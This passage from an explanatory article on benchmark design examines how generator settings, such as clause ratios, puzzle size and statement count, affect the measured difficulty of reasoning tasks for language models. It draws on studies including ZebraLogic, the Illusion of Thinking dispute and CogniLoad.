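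Guessing moves the best point. If a model that doesn't know the answer still has a chance c of getting it right, the curve becomes

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

For a yes-or-no question, c is 0.5, so the score never falls much below 50%, however hard the question is. These questions are most informative when a model gets them right about 81% of the time. Even then, they provide only 0.09 units of information, about a third as much as the best questions that can't be answered by guessing.

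None of these formulas includes a generator's settings. The tester controls the number of objects or clauses and has to find out whether b rises with it.

### Why more constraints can make a puzzle easier

Difficulty does not always rise with the parameter. The best-known exception is 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of three-variable clauses. *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) recounts that some computer scientists in the 1980s thought NP-complete problems like this one were easy on average and that hard instances were difficult to find. In 1991 Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor asked where the hard instances were. For random 3SAT, they turned out to be formulas with about 4.26 clauses per variable.

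Since any assignment (a way of setting the variables) has a 7/8 chance of satisfying each clause, a random formula with n variables and m clauses has, on average,

2ⁿ × (7/8)^m

solutions. With 75 variables, the average falls quickly as the number of clauses grows:

| Clauses per variable | Clauses | Average number of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 262 | about 24 million |
| 4.26 | 320 | about 10,000 |
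| 5.5 | 412 | about 0.05 |

At low ratios of clauses to variables, almost any sensible search finds a solution. At high ratios, the clauses contradict one another so quickly that a solver can abandon each line of search after a few choices. Near 4.26, the average number of solutions doesn't show how widely formulas vary, since some have a great many solutions and many have none. A solver often has to search deeply before it discovers that an early choice was wrong.

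*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) reproduced the pattern with MiniSat, a standard solver, on formulas with 75 variables. The solver's median number of decisions rose to a peak near 4.26 clauses per variable and then fell. Around the same ratio, the share of formulas with a solution dropped from nearly all to nearly none. A tester who kept adding clauses would eventually make the test easier.

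The problem remains even when each formula is built to have a solution. If the generator keeps only clauses that a hidden assignment satisfies, each variable appears in the form that matches its hidden value four times out of seven. Adding clauses therefore makes it easier to infer the hidden values by counting whether each variable appears more often plain or negated. At a ratio of 20, a variable appears in about 60 clauses, and this count gives the right value for about 87% of variables.

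The number of variables is a better difficulty parameter, provided the ratio of clauses to variables stays fixed. The NP-complete challenge described earlier raised the number of variables at a fixed ratio, but it used one clause per variable, far below the peak in difficulty. Srivastava and colleagues varied both in BeyondBench, with 4 to 12 variables and ratios from 2.5 to 4.5. That range would cross the peak for large formulas, but with 12 variables a program can try all 4,096 assignments almost instantly, so difficulty for a solver is hardly a factor.

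### Whether language models find the same instances hard

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) found that several language models struggle in the same region as solvers. It presented formulas with up to ten variables as menu problems, in which the model had to choose dishes so that every guest either got something they liked or avoided something they disliked. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other general-purpose models did well at low and high ratios of clauses to variables, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the ratio where difficulty for solvers peaks. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones.

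On solvable formulas, the number of solutions explained part of the pattern. Most models did better when a formula had more solutions, while DeepSeek-R1's accuracy barely depended on the number. The recovery at high ratios is harder to interpret because nearly all of those formulas are unsolvable. A model that answers "unsolvable" whenever a formula has many constraints will usually be right.

Zhang, Chen and Chen got a different result with larger formulas. They gave 12 models random 75-variable formulas, with 320 formulas at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost every time, so their accuracy was close to 100% at a ratio of 3.5 and close to zero from 5.0 upward. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o1 were the clearest exceptions.

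Accuracy falls as the tester adds clauses, mainly because "satisfiable" is the right answer for a smaller share of the formulas. Most models' answers hardly changed. A steady decline in scores therefore doesn't by itself show that a setting makes the reasoning harder.

To separate reasoning from bias, the researchers built pairs of nearly identical formulas. They took an unsatisfiable formula and made it satisfiable by changing one literal (a variable or its negation) or deleting one clause. A model got credit for a pair only if it classified both formulas correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" would classify 50% of the formulas correctly but get no credit for any pair.

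With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 was around 50% accurate. Pair scores often fell below 20%, which is lower than the 25% expected from coin flips, so they reflect a strong bias toward one answer rather than finer differences in ability. GPT-5's pair score fell from 79% with 25 variables to 35% with 50, although only about a fifth of its runs with 50 variables finished. The pairs came from formulas with ratios between 3.5 and 4.0, which suggests that adding variables within a narrow range of ratios does make the task harder for models.

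Solver time would not always have predicted this. In 2SAT, each clause has only two variables, and a solver's work grows only in proportion to the formula's length. Yet Claude Opus 4's scores collapsed as the number of variables rose to 50, while GPT-5 continued to do well. A plausible reason is that a longer formula gives a model more to keep track of, which takes a program almost no extra computation.

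Sampling near the peak is still useful for yes-or-no problems. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) recommends sampling where about half of formulas are satisfiable, because surface patterns reveal less about the answer there. Requiring a solution whenever one exists also helps, but models can still guess on unsolvable items, as MathConstraint's results showed. A benchmark should therefore report solvable and unsolvable items separately at each setting. Otherwise a change in their proportions can look like a change in difficulty. Worse, a generator that never checks solvability can mark models wrong for failing to solve impossible problems, as happened with some river-crossing puzzles.

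### Search space and solver effort

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, chose a puzzle in which size and difficulty are more closely linked. Several houses stand in a row, and each has an occupant with a different name, drink, hobby and so on. The model has to work out who lives where from clues such as "The person who likes milk is Eric". With N houses and M attributes, the number of possible arrangements is

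(N!)^M

A puzzle with three houses and four attributes has 1,296 possible arrangements, while one with four houses and three attributes has 13,824, even though both grids have 12 cells to fill. The largest puzzles, with six houses and six attributes, have about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

The generator starts from a random solution and lists every clue that is true of it. It then removes clues one at a time, as long as a solver confirms that only one solution remains. Removing these clues keeps large puzzles from becoming easy, because they would give away answers that the model should have to deduce.

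The researchers also measured difficulty by counting conflicts, the points at which a solver called Z3 reached a contradiction and had to backtrack. They averaged the count over 32 runs per puzzle. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by straightforward deduction, whatever its size.

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each of 25 grid sizes. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that selected models solved completely, grouped by the number of possible arrangements.

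| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| o1-mini | 87.5 | 76.8 | 39.0 | 12.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Every model's score falls with each increase in puzzle size, but no single size separates all five models. On the smallest puzzles, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are less than three points apart, about one standard error of the difference. On the next group they are 48 points apart. The largest puzzles separate o1 from DeepSeek-R1 but no longer separate Claude from Llama, because both solve almost none of them.

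Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and kept its best result, but ran models outside the o1 family only once, so part of o1's 14-point lead on the largest puzzles may come from the extra attempts. The scores show how well the scale works, but they date from early 2025, and testing today's best models would probably require larger grids.

Solver effort matched model effort better on these grid puzzles than on 3SAT. OpenAI's o1-preview used about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, and its token use levelled off above about 30 conflicts. Most models struggled beyond 20. But larger grids tend to produce more conflicts, so these results do not show whether backtracking or size made the puzzles hard. A tester could separate the two by comparing puzzles of the same size with different numbers of conflicts.

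### Checks of intended orderings

Many generators have no mathematical measure of difficulty. Their designers label some settings "easy" and others "hard", and only model results can show whether the labels are right.

Berseth (2026), in *Agentick*, did this check for 37 tasks in which an agent moves around a grid to collect keys, push boxes or avoid obstacles. Each task has four levels, which change several things at once, such as the size of the grid, the number of objects and the length of an episode. Four agents attempted 25 generated instances of every task at each level:

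| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B trained on expert examples | 64.7% | 46.7% | 36.9% | 30.3% |
| PPO (trained by trial and error) | 60.6% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.4% | 33.2% | 22.3% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.5% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 9.8% |

Success fell with each increase in level for all four agents, which is good evidence that the ordering holds on average. The evidence is weaker for the last increase because, with 925 episodes per level, Qwen3.5-4B's drop from 11.0% to 9.8% is less than one standard error, and GPT-5 mini's drop is just under two.

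An average over 37 tasks can also hide tasks that don't follow the pattern. On five reasoning tasks, including graph colouring and a puzzle about switching off lights, GPT-5 mini and two other language models never succeeded at the hard level. Their scores on these tasks therefore can't be used to rank them at that level, and can't fall further at the expert level.

PPO beats GPT-5 mini by 11 points at the easy level but trails it at every other level. This reversal cannot happen in the simple response model, where the agent with more ability has the better chance on every item. PPO also trained separately on each task and level, so a harder level made both its training and its test harder. The levels may be in the right order for both agents, but a single difficulty value per level cannot describe both agents' results.

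An ordering can also hold for a strong model and be almost invisible in a weak one. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, adapted 20 visual tests from a set that psychologists use with people, and called the result VisFactor. For 12 of the tests they wrote generators whose settings include the size of a grid, the amount of visual noise and the number of times a sheet of paper is folded. The average scores were:

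| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.6 | 60.4 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.9 | 23.2 | 22.0 |

GPT-4.1's scores barely fell between the normal and hard settings, and on some tests it did better on the hard version. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect, meaning the model was too weak for the added difficulty to show. GPT-5.5 never did better on a harder version of any test, which supports their explanation.

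They do not show that every setting works, though. Only 6 of the 12 tests became harder for GPT-5.5 at both steps. Four became harder at one step and stayed level at the other, and GPT-5.5 scored 100% throughout on the remaining two. The steps were also uneven. On a test of finding a shape hidden in a pattern, GPT-5.5's score fell from 93.8% to 25% to 6.3%, so most of the useful range lies between the easy and normal settings, where the test had no items.

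How much one parameter affects difficulty can depend on another. In one memory test, the model sees pictures paired with numbers and has to recall the number that belongs to a given picture. With pictures of ordinary objects, GPT-4.1 scored 90% with 10 pairs and 93% with 80. With abstract line patterns, which the model could not easily put into words, its score fell from 79% to 33% over the same range.

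Yuan and colleagues also reduced the average chance of guessing correctly from 22.5% to 2.9%, for example by turning a five-option question into five yes-or-no questions, all of which the model must answer correctly. This reveals differences among low scores, but it also makes the test harder. On one test of rotated shapes, GPT-5.5 got 88% of the individual questions right but only 50% of the groups of eight. A tester who changes the grouping and the task setting together cannot tell which change lowered the score.

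Difficulty levels taken from human psychology are even less reliable. *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts abstract grid puzzles into four levels. The first involves attributes such as size, the second spatial changes, the third sequences of steps, and the fourth physical concepts such as gravity. Average scores generally fell as the level rose, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.9% on the first level and 62.8% on the second, and o1-mini did better on the third than on the second.

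The difficulty of individual tasks matched the intended levels less closely. OpenAI's o1 solved 53% of the planning puzzles in the third level but only 7% of the symmetry puzzles in the second. Raising the complexity of counting puzzles had little effect on any model, while most models failed planning puzzles once the puzzles needed two steps. As with the order-sensitive blicket condition, even sensible guesses about difficulty needed to be tested.

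### Finding useful settings

The simplest method is a pilot sweep, in which the tester generates a few items at each of many settings, runs the models on them and looks for the range where success falls from high to low. Twenty items at each of eight settings take 160 attempts per model. At a success rate of 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to find the range but not to rank the models.

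A sweep should include settings well past the point where models start to fail, because scores may rise again, as in 3SAT. The tester has to vary settings that might interact, such as the number of pairs and the type of picture, in combination. Once the sweep has found the window, the tester can generate new items for the final comparison, since reusing items from the sweep would favour whichever models happened to do well on them.

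Adaptive item selection uses the model's earlier answers to choose each new item, instead of running a fixed sweep. A simple version gives a harder item after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. More refined versions estimate the model's ability after each answer and pick the item that is most informative at that ability. With 100 items that the model has about a 50% chance of answering correctly, the estimate has a standard error of 0.2 on the ability scale. If the items were spread evenly over difficulties from −4 to 4, the same precision would take about 200 items for a model in the middle of that range.

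This saving depends on knowing the difficulty of each setting in advance, and on difficulty rising with the setting. Suppose a program adjusts the clause ratio in random 3SAT, and a model solves every problem except those near the peak in difficulty. The model would get very different results depending on where the program starts. Starting from a ratio of 3, the program moves upward until the model begins to fail near 4.26. Starting from 7, the model answers everything correctly, so the program keeps moving up and never finds the weakness.

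Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Benchmark Design*, use a language model to search for settings. Their method, called BeTaL, works as follows:

1. The user describes the task, lists the settings and their permitted ranges, and chooses a target score ρ for the model under test.
2. A second model, the designer, proposes a value for every setting. The program corrects any value outside its range.
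3. The generator produces a small set of problems, and the model under test attempts them and gets a score ρ̂.
4. The program calculates the gap |ρ̂ − ρ| and adds the settings and the score to the designer's next prompt.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, ten in the experiments, the program returns the settings with the smallest gap.

The researchers tried this on o4-mini, with target scores of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The tasks were finding a series of arithmetic operations that turns one number into another, tracking pieces on a moving board, and serving airline customers. The table shows the average distance between score and target, in percentage points, on a larger set of problems generated after the search.

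| Search method | Arithmetic | Moving board | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search that reuses good settings | 13.1 | 8.4 | 21.3 |
| BeTaL with GPT-5 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| BeTaL with Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| BeTaL with Grok 4 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |

Dsouza and colleagues describe BeTaL's improvement over other methods as two- to fourfold, but its improvement over random search is smaller, between 1.1 and 2.8 times. They repeated each experiment only three times, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval around GPT-5's 5.3-point error on the moving board extends almost 13 points either way. BeTaL had the lowest average error on every task, but the advantage of any one designer model is far from certain.

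The search makes the settings look more accurate than they are. With GPT-5 as designer, the moving-board settings missed their targets by 0.4 points during the search but by 5.3 on the later problems. Much of this gap is expected when a program keeps the best of ten results from small samples, since some will land near the target by luck.

Errors of this size often matter little for comparing models. If the tester aims for 50% and gets 37% or 63%, each item provides 0.23 units of information instead of 0.25, and the tester needs about 7% more items to make up for it. The same 13-point error at a target of 90% could put the model at the ceiling. The method also made its largest errors at the extreme targets, 90% for the moving board and airline tasks and 25% for arithmetic.

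A design flaw made it hard to increase the arithmetic task's difficulty. Each operation combines a number with itself, so any subtraction gives zero. A ten-step problem that ends in a subtraction can therefore be solved with a single subtraction, because the verifier accepts any series of operations that gives the right result. Adding steps doesn't reliably make such problems harder, and a designer model can only work around the flaw by choosing other operations.

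BeTaL also needs a working generator and verifier, and a list of the settings it may change. When Claude Opus 4.1 proposed that list for the airline task, the errors at the two easiest targets reached 24.4 points with GPT-5 as designer, compared with 15.6 for a list written by people. The search also tunes the settings to a target score for one model. Settings that bring o4-mini to 50% may still let a stronger model reach the maximum score, so a comparison of several models needs a target for the group. And because the method rewards only closeness to the target, it doesn't favor a harder reasoning problem over one that is merely longer or more confusingly worded.

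## Does a harder setting still test the same ability?

A bigger puzzle usually takes more steps, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A test of planning can therefore become a test of something else, such as how accurately a model copies a long list. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started a dispute about this when it reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle passes a certain level of complexity. Critics replied that many of the failures came from the design of the test.

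### Four puzzles and a collapse

Each of the four puzzles in the study has one main setting, n:

| Puzzle | Task | What n counts | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap the red and blue checkers in a row by sliding them forward or jumping over one of the other colour | Checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
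| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Actor-agent pairs | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top ones | Blocks | Grows roughly in proportion to n |

The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes at least 1,023 moves, while the checker-jumping puzzle with ten checkers of each colour takes 120. The River Crossing boat held two people in puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people in larger ones.

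The models had to write out every move without tools, and a program checked each move. Most comparisons were between two versions of a model, one of which wrote a long chain of reasoning before answering. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On the smallest puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions were ahead on medium-sized puzzles, but both scored close to zero on the largest ones. As puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were mostly far below their output limit. Giving them an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping hardly changed the size at which they failed. Shojaee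 and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single mistake ruins the solution. Its chance of completing T steps is then

P(T) = p^T

Setting this equal to a success rate s and solving for T gives the length of task that the model completes with that probability:

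T = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Success over 20 steps | Over 255 steps (8 disks) | Over 1,023 steps (10 disks) | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 8% | under 0.01% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 77% | 36% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 97% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

In Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves. If a model's accuracy on each move stays the same, an extra disk therefore roughly squares its success rate. A model that solves a puzzle 90% of the time would solve the next size 81% of the time, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% with each further disk. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a collapse, even though the model is as good at each move as before.

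DeepSeek-R1's results fit this pattern at the only point where the numbers can be checked. The model succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, so the pattern predicts about 3% with nine, or less than one success in 25 attempts. The study reports that its accuracy collapsed at nine disks.

Other results don't fit a constant step accuracy, which would put the first mistake after about the same number of moves on average, whatever the size of the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake after about 100 moves with ten disks, but sometimes before the 50th move with twelve. In BeyondBench, Srivastava and colleagues found that most open models did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. If step accuracy were constant, going from five disks to six would only cut an 80% success rate to about 64%. In these cases, the models must have become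 less accurate at each step or changed what they were doing.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the collapse by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most likely next token. The model then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but not unreliable execution, because the most likely token can also be wrong. Tower of Hanoi also has only one starting position for each number of disks, so a model with no randomness gives nearly the same answer every time. A success rate of 18% with sampling will therefore usually fall to zero without it.

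### Whether the answers were too long

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short preprint. Lawsen is the only listed author but credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The preprint server does not allow models to be listed as authors. Lawsen revised the preprint after readers found mistakes, one of which affects its main argument.

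The first version assumed that a model rewrites the complete list of moves at every step of its reasoning. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and a model with a 64,000-token limit would run out of tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that models write the final list directly.

At about 10 tokens per move, that list takes 2,550 tokens for eight disks, 40,950 for twelve and 81,910 for thirteen. The limit therefore makes puzzles with thirteen or more disks impossible, but it cannot explain a collapse at eight or nine. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks.

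Lawsen then argued that models choose to stop early, and quoted a replication on Twitter in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep its answer short. This may explain some failures, but a model that only stops early makes no wrong moves, whereas the models in the original study usually made one after 40 to 50 of the 255 moves needed for eight disks.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and starting each new prompt from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often cycled through legal moves without getting closer to a solution.

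This is good evidence that long answers were not the only problem. But all 255 moves still had to be right, so it does not establish Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' conclusion that the puzzle's structure was too complex for the model. They also made only ten attempts at each size, and ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

### Crossings that nobody can make

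Lawsen was right about a more serious error. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the original study counted every failure on these puzzles against the models. Lawsen adds that models got no credit for recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but gives no example of a model doing so.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped these invalid puzzles from the revised study, but the failures on smaller puzzles remain. They point out that the models they tested mostly failed from three pairs onward, and three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

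The replication used only solvable crossings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures depended on unsolvable puzzles, but this can't explain why the earlier models failed with three pairs. Gemini solved that puzzle easily, more likely because it was a better model.

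Crossing with 100 pairs is easy because a boat that holds four allows a simple routine. One pair acts as the crew, takes another pair across, returns, and repeats this until everyone has crossed. Nobody is separated from their own agent, so no crossing can break the rules. The routine takes 2n − 3 crossings for n pairs, or 197 for 100 pairs, so adding pairs only makes it longer.

A boat for three cannot carry two pairs at once, so the solver has to split pairs up and search for one of the few safe orders. Such a boat can take at most five pairs across. With a fourth seat, two pairs can cross together, and the solver can follow a routine instead of searching.

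The original study's size setting also mixed these two kinds of difficulty. When the number of pairs rose from three to four, the boat grew from two seats to three. At most three pairs can cross using a two-seat boat, and at most five using a three-seat boat, so the four-pair puzzle is less tightly constrained in this respect.

### Weak reasoning or unreliable execution

A researcher can separate planning from execution by giving the model the plan and seeing whether it still fails. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) does this with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

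Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the 15th turn. If its accuracy had been the same at every step, it would have been about 95.5% or lower. Its accuracy on the first step was well above that, so it must have fallen as the task went on.

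Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause by editing the record of each model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. When they inserted mistakes, the models made more mistakes of their own. They call this effect self-conditioning. It makes p^T too high, because one error raises the chance of the next. Qwen3 models with their thinking mode turned on did not show the effect.

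The researchers also measured how many numbers a reasoning model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, these results imply the following:

| Model | Step accuracy | Expected success over 20 steps | Expected success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 95% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 99.95% | 99.0% | 77% |
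| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.81% | 96.3% | 39% |

This is the best case for using length as a difficulty parameter. A 20-step test would barely separate the first two models, but a 500-step test would separate them easily and still measure the same skill. The step accuracies are rough estimates, since a model can add numbers in groups instead of one after another.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied the same idea to Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. To complete a task that long half the time, a model working alone could afford only one mistake in about 1.5 million moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, and built a scaffold around it:

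1. Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position.
2. The program discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the model made more mistakes in such replies.
3. The program keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other, and then moves on.

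If the correct answer competes with a single wrong one and needs a lead of k votes, the chance that it wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With a step accuracy of 99.9%, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing all the moves, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The actual run finished without an error.

The model did not find the strategy or keep track of the puzzle, so the result does not refute the claim that reasoning models fail when they work alone. But it does show that no single move in a large puzzle is too hard for the model. The error rate per move also stayed about the same in tests with different numbers of disks, so adding disks makes this puzzle longer without making each move harder.

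That also changes how to interpret the original experiment with the supplied algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues were surprised that supplying the algorithm didn't help, and concluded that models have trouble following logical steps. If finding the algorithm had been the obstacle, supplying it should have raised the scores, so the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles mostly tested execution. The experiment is less informative for Checker Jumping, because the algorithm in the prompt was a trial-and-error search that left the model to discover which moves worked.

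### The same puzzles in 2026

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models a better strategy for Checker Jumping that reaches the solution without backtracking. They then prompted the models for one move at a time, with voting. Under this method, o4-mini succeeded in 76% of attempts with 11 checkers of each colour but only 16% with 12.

Voting failed because the errors were concentrated in a few moves. The model almost never got the other moves wrong, but it got these wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the wrong answer. Different models had trouble with different moves, which suggests the moves themselves were not especially hard.

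The models failed because, although they usually chose the right move, they miscopied the board afterward. In a long row of identical red checkers, o4-mini would leave one out, and GPT-5.2 would add an extra blue one. Tower of Hanoi avoids this problem because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the squares, but they did not test this. If they are right, the new notation would make large instances much easier without changing the puzzle's logic.

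Their own method had the model predict eight moves ahead at difficult points and combine predictions from neighbouring positions. With this method, o4-mini succeeded in 56% of attempts with 12 checkers of each colour, and GPT-5.2 succeeded in 80% with 17, which takes 323 moves. GPT-5.2 ran at a low reasoning setting and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these results don't show the limits of current models.

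In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report high accuracy on small puzzles and sharp drops beyond a certain size. They attribute the drops to brittle shortcuts, arguing that a model that followed an algorithm would lose accuracy gradually.

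The way errors compound contradicts that argument. A model that follows the Tower of Hanoi algorithm with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks and under 2% with twelve. The researchers also define the collapse point as the size at which accuracy falls fastest. Every declining curve has such a point, so finding one does not show whether the decline was sudden or gradual.

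Their published checking procedure for Checker Jumping is also faulty, because it accepts a jump over any checker when the rules allow only jumps over checkers of the other colour.

Asking for code instead of a list of moves changes the task far more than using a newer model does. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. The solution has 32,767 moves, but the models wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" without giving figures and says there were too few trials for a firm estimate. The result is still easy to believe, because the program is a textbook exercise and the same code works for five disks or fifteen.

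Shojaee and colleagues reject tools for this reason. They compare the puzzles to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand, although software could give the answer at once. This is reasonable for studying what a model can do unaided. But someone testing whether a model can complete a long task would allow code, and the number of disks would then hardly matter. Access to tools also changed both the scores and the ranking on MathConstraint.

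### Varying one source of difficulty at a time

In the puzzle studies, length was hard to separate from other kinds of difficulty because a single setting changed both. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a puzzle generator with three separate settings. Its puzzles describe several people and then change their attributes through a series of statements, such as "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music". The model has to apply the statements in order and then answer a question about one person.

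| Setting | What it changes | Values tested |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of statements | 20 to 250 |
| Intrinsic difficulty | Number of people, attributes, possible values and conditions per statement | 1 to 10 |
| Relevant share | Percentage of statements that affect the person in question | 5% to 95% |

The researchers tested 22 models on all 140 combinations. Because every length appears with every difficulty, they could isolate the effect of one setting by averaging over the other two.

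Length had the largest effect. As puzzles grew from 20 to 50 statements, accuracy fell from 89% to 66% for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, but only from 100% to 98% for GPT-5. GPT-5's accuracy fell more with intrinsic difficulty, from 100% at the lowest level to 82% at the highest. Part of the length effect may come from a limit of 32,000 tokens on the prompt and answer together, which leaves less room for reasoning when a puzzle is long.

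Many models did worst when roughly half the statements were relevant and better at either extreme, so the relevant share did not work as a simple difficulty setting. With 100 statements, raising the share from 25% to 75% removes 50 distractors but adds 50 changes for the model to follow. A tester can separate these effects by keeping the number of relevant statements fixed. The generator's settings already allow this, since 50 statements at 50%, 100 at 25% and 250 at 10% all contain 25 relevant ones, with 25, 75 and 225 distractors.

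Raising the intrinsic difficulty also changes several things at once. Higher levels add possible answers, so the chance of guessing correctly falls from one in three to one in eleven. This hardly affects GPT-5, but it could explain part of the decline among the weakest models, which score 10% to 15% at the top level. The number of people may matter less than it seems, because an efficient solver can check each statement against only the person in the question.

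A single difficulty score would also have hidden differences between models. Kaiser and colleagues estimated the point at which each model's accuracy would fall to 50%. GPT-5's estimate was higher for the number of statements (383, compared with 357 for o3), but o3's was higher for intrinsic difficulty (19.1, compared with 14.8 for GPT-5). The reversal is only suggestive, because these estimates lie beyond the tested range and each model was given only ten puzzles per combination.

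### Watching for a change of method

Even a well-separated setting can lead a model to solve the problem in a different way. Petty, Hu and colleagues looked for this in *RELIC*, using a task from formal language theory. The model receives a grammar, a list of rules for building strings of symbols, and has to say whether the rules can produce a given string. One rule might turn S into A followed by B, and others might turn A and B into particular symbols.

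The generator can vary the number of rules and the length of the string. The work that standard methods need grows in proportion to

G × ℓ³

where G is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string. Doubling the number of rules doubles the work, but going from 10 symbols to 50 multiplies it by 125. This gives the researchers a prediction to compare with the model's behaviour. A model that keeps using a valid method should write much more reasoning as the string gets longer.

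Most models did well on small grammars with short strings, but all of them did little better than guessing on the larger grammars. The reasoning models, including o3 and o4-mini, did not write enough to match the increase in difficulty, and on harder problems they even began to write less. Where the reasoning was visible, models had often switched from a systematic search to unreliable rules of thumb or guesses. These results come from models available in spring 2025, so they are weak evidence of current ability, but the same checks can be used on any model.

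The benchmark's easy settings measure whether a model can carry out a search, while its hard settings measure whether the model keeps searching when the work becomes long. Both may be worth measuring, but a score that averages them does not show which ability a model lacks.

A model may use shorter reasoning because it has given up or because the problem is easy for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, used few tokens on the river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs because it had an easy routine to follow. To tell which explanation applies, a tester needs to look at accuracy and reasoning length together, and read some of the reasoning where the developer makes it available.

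### When a new setting makes a new test

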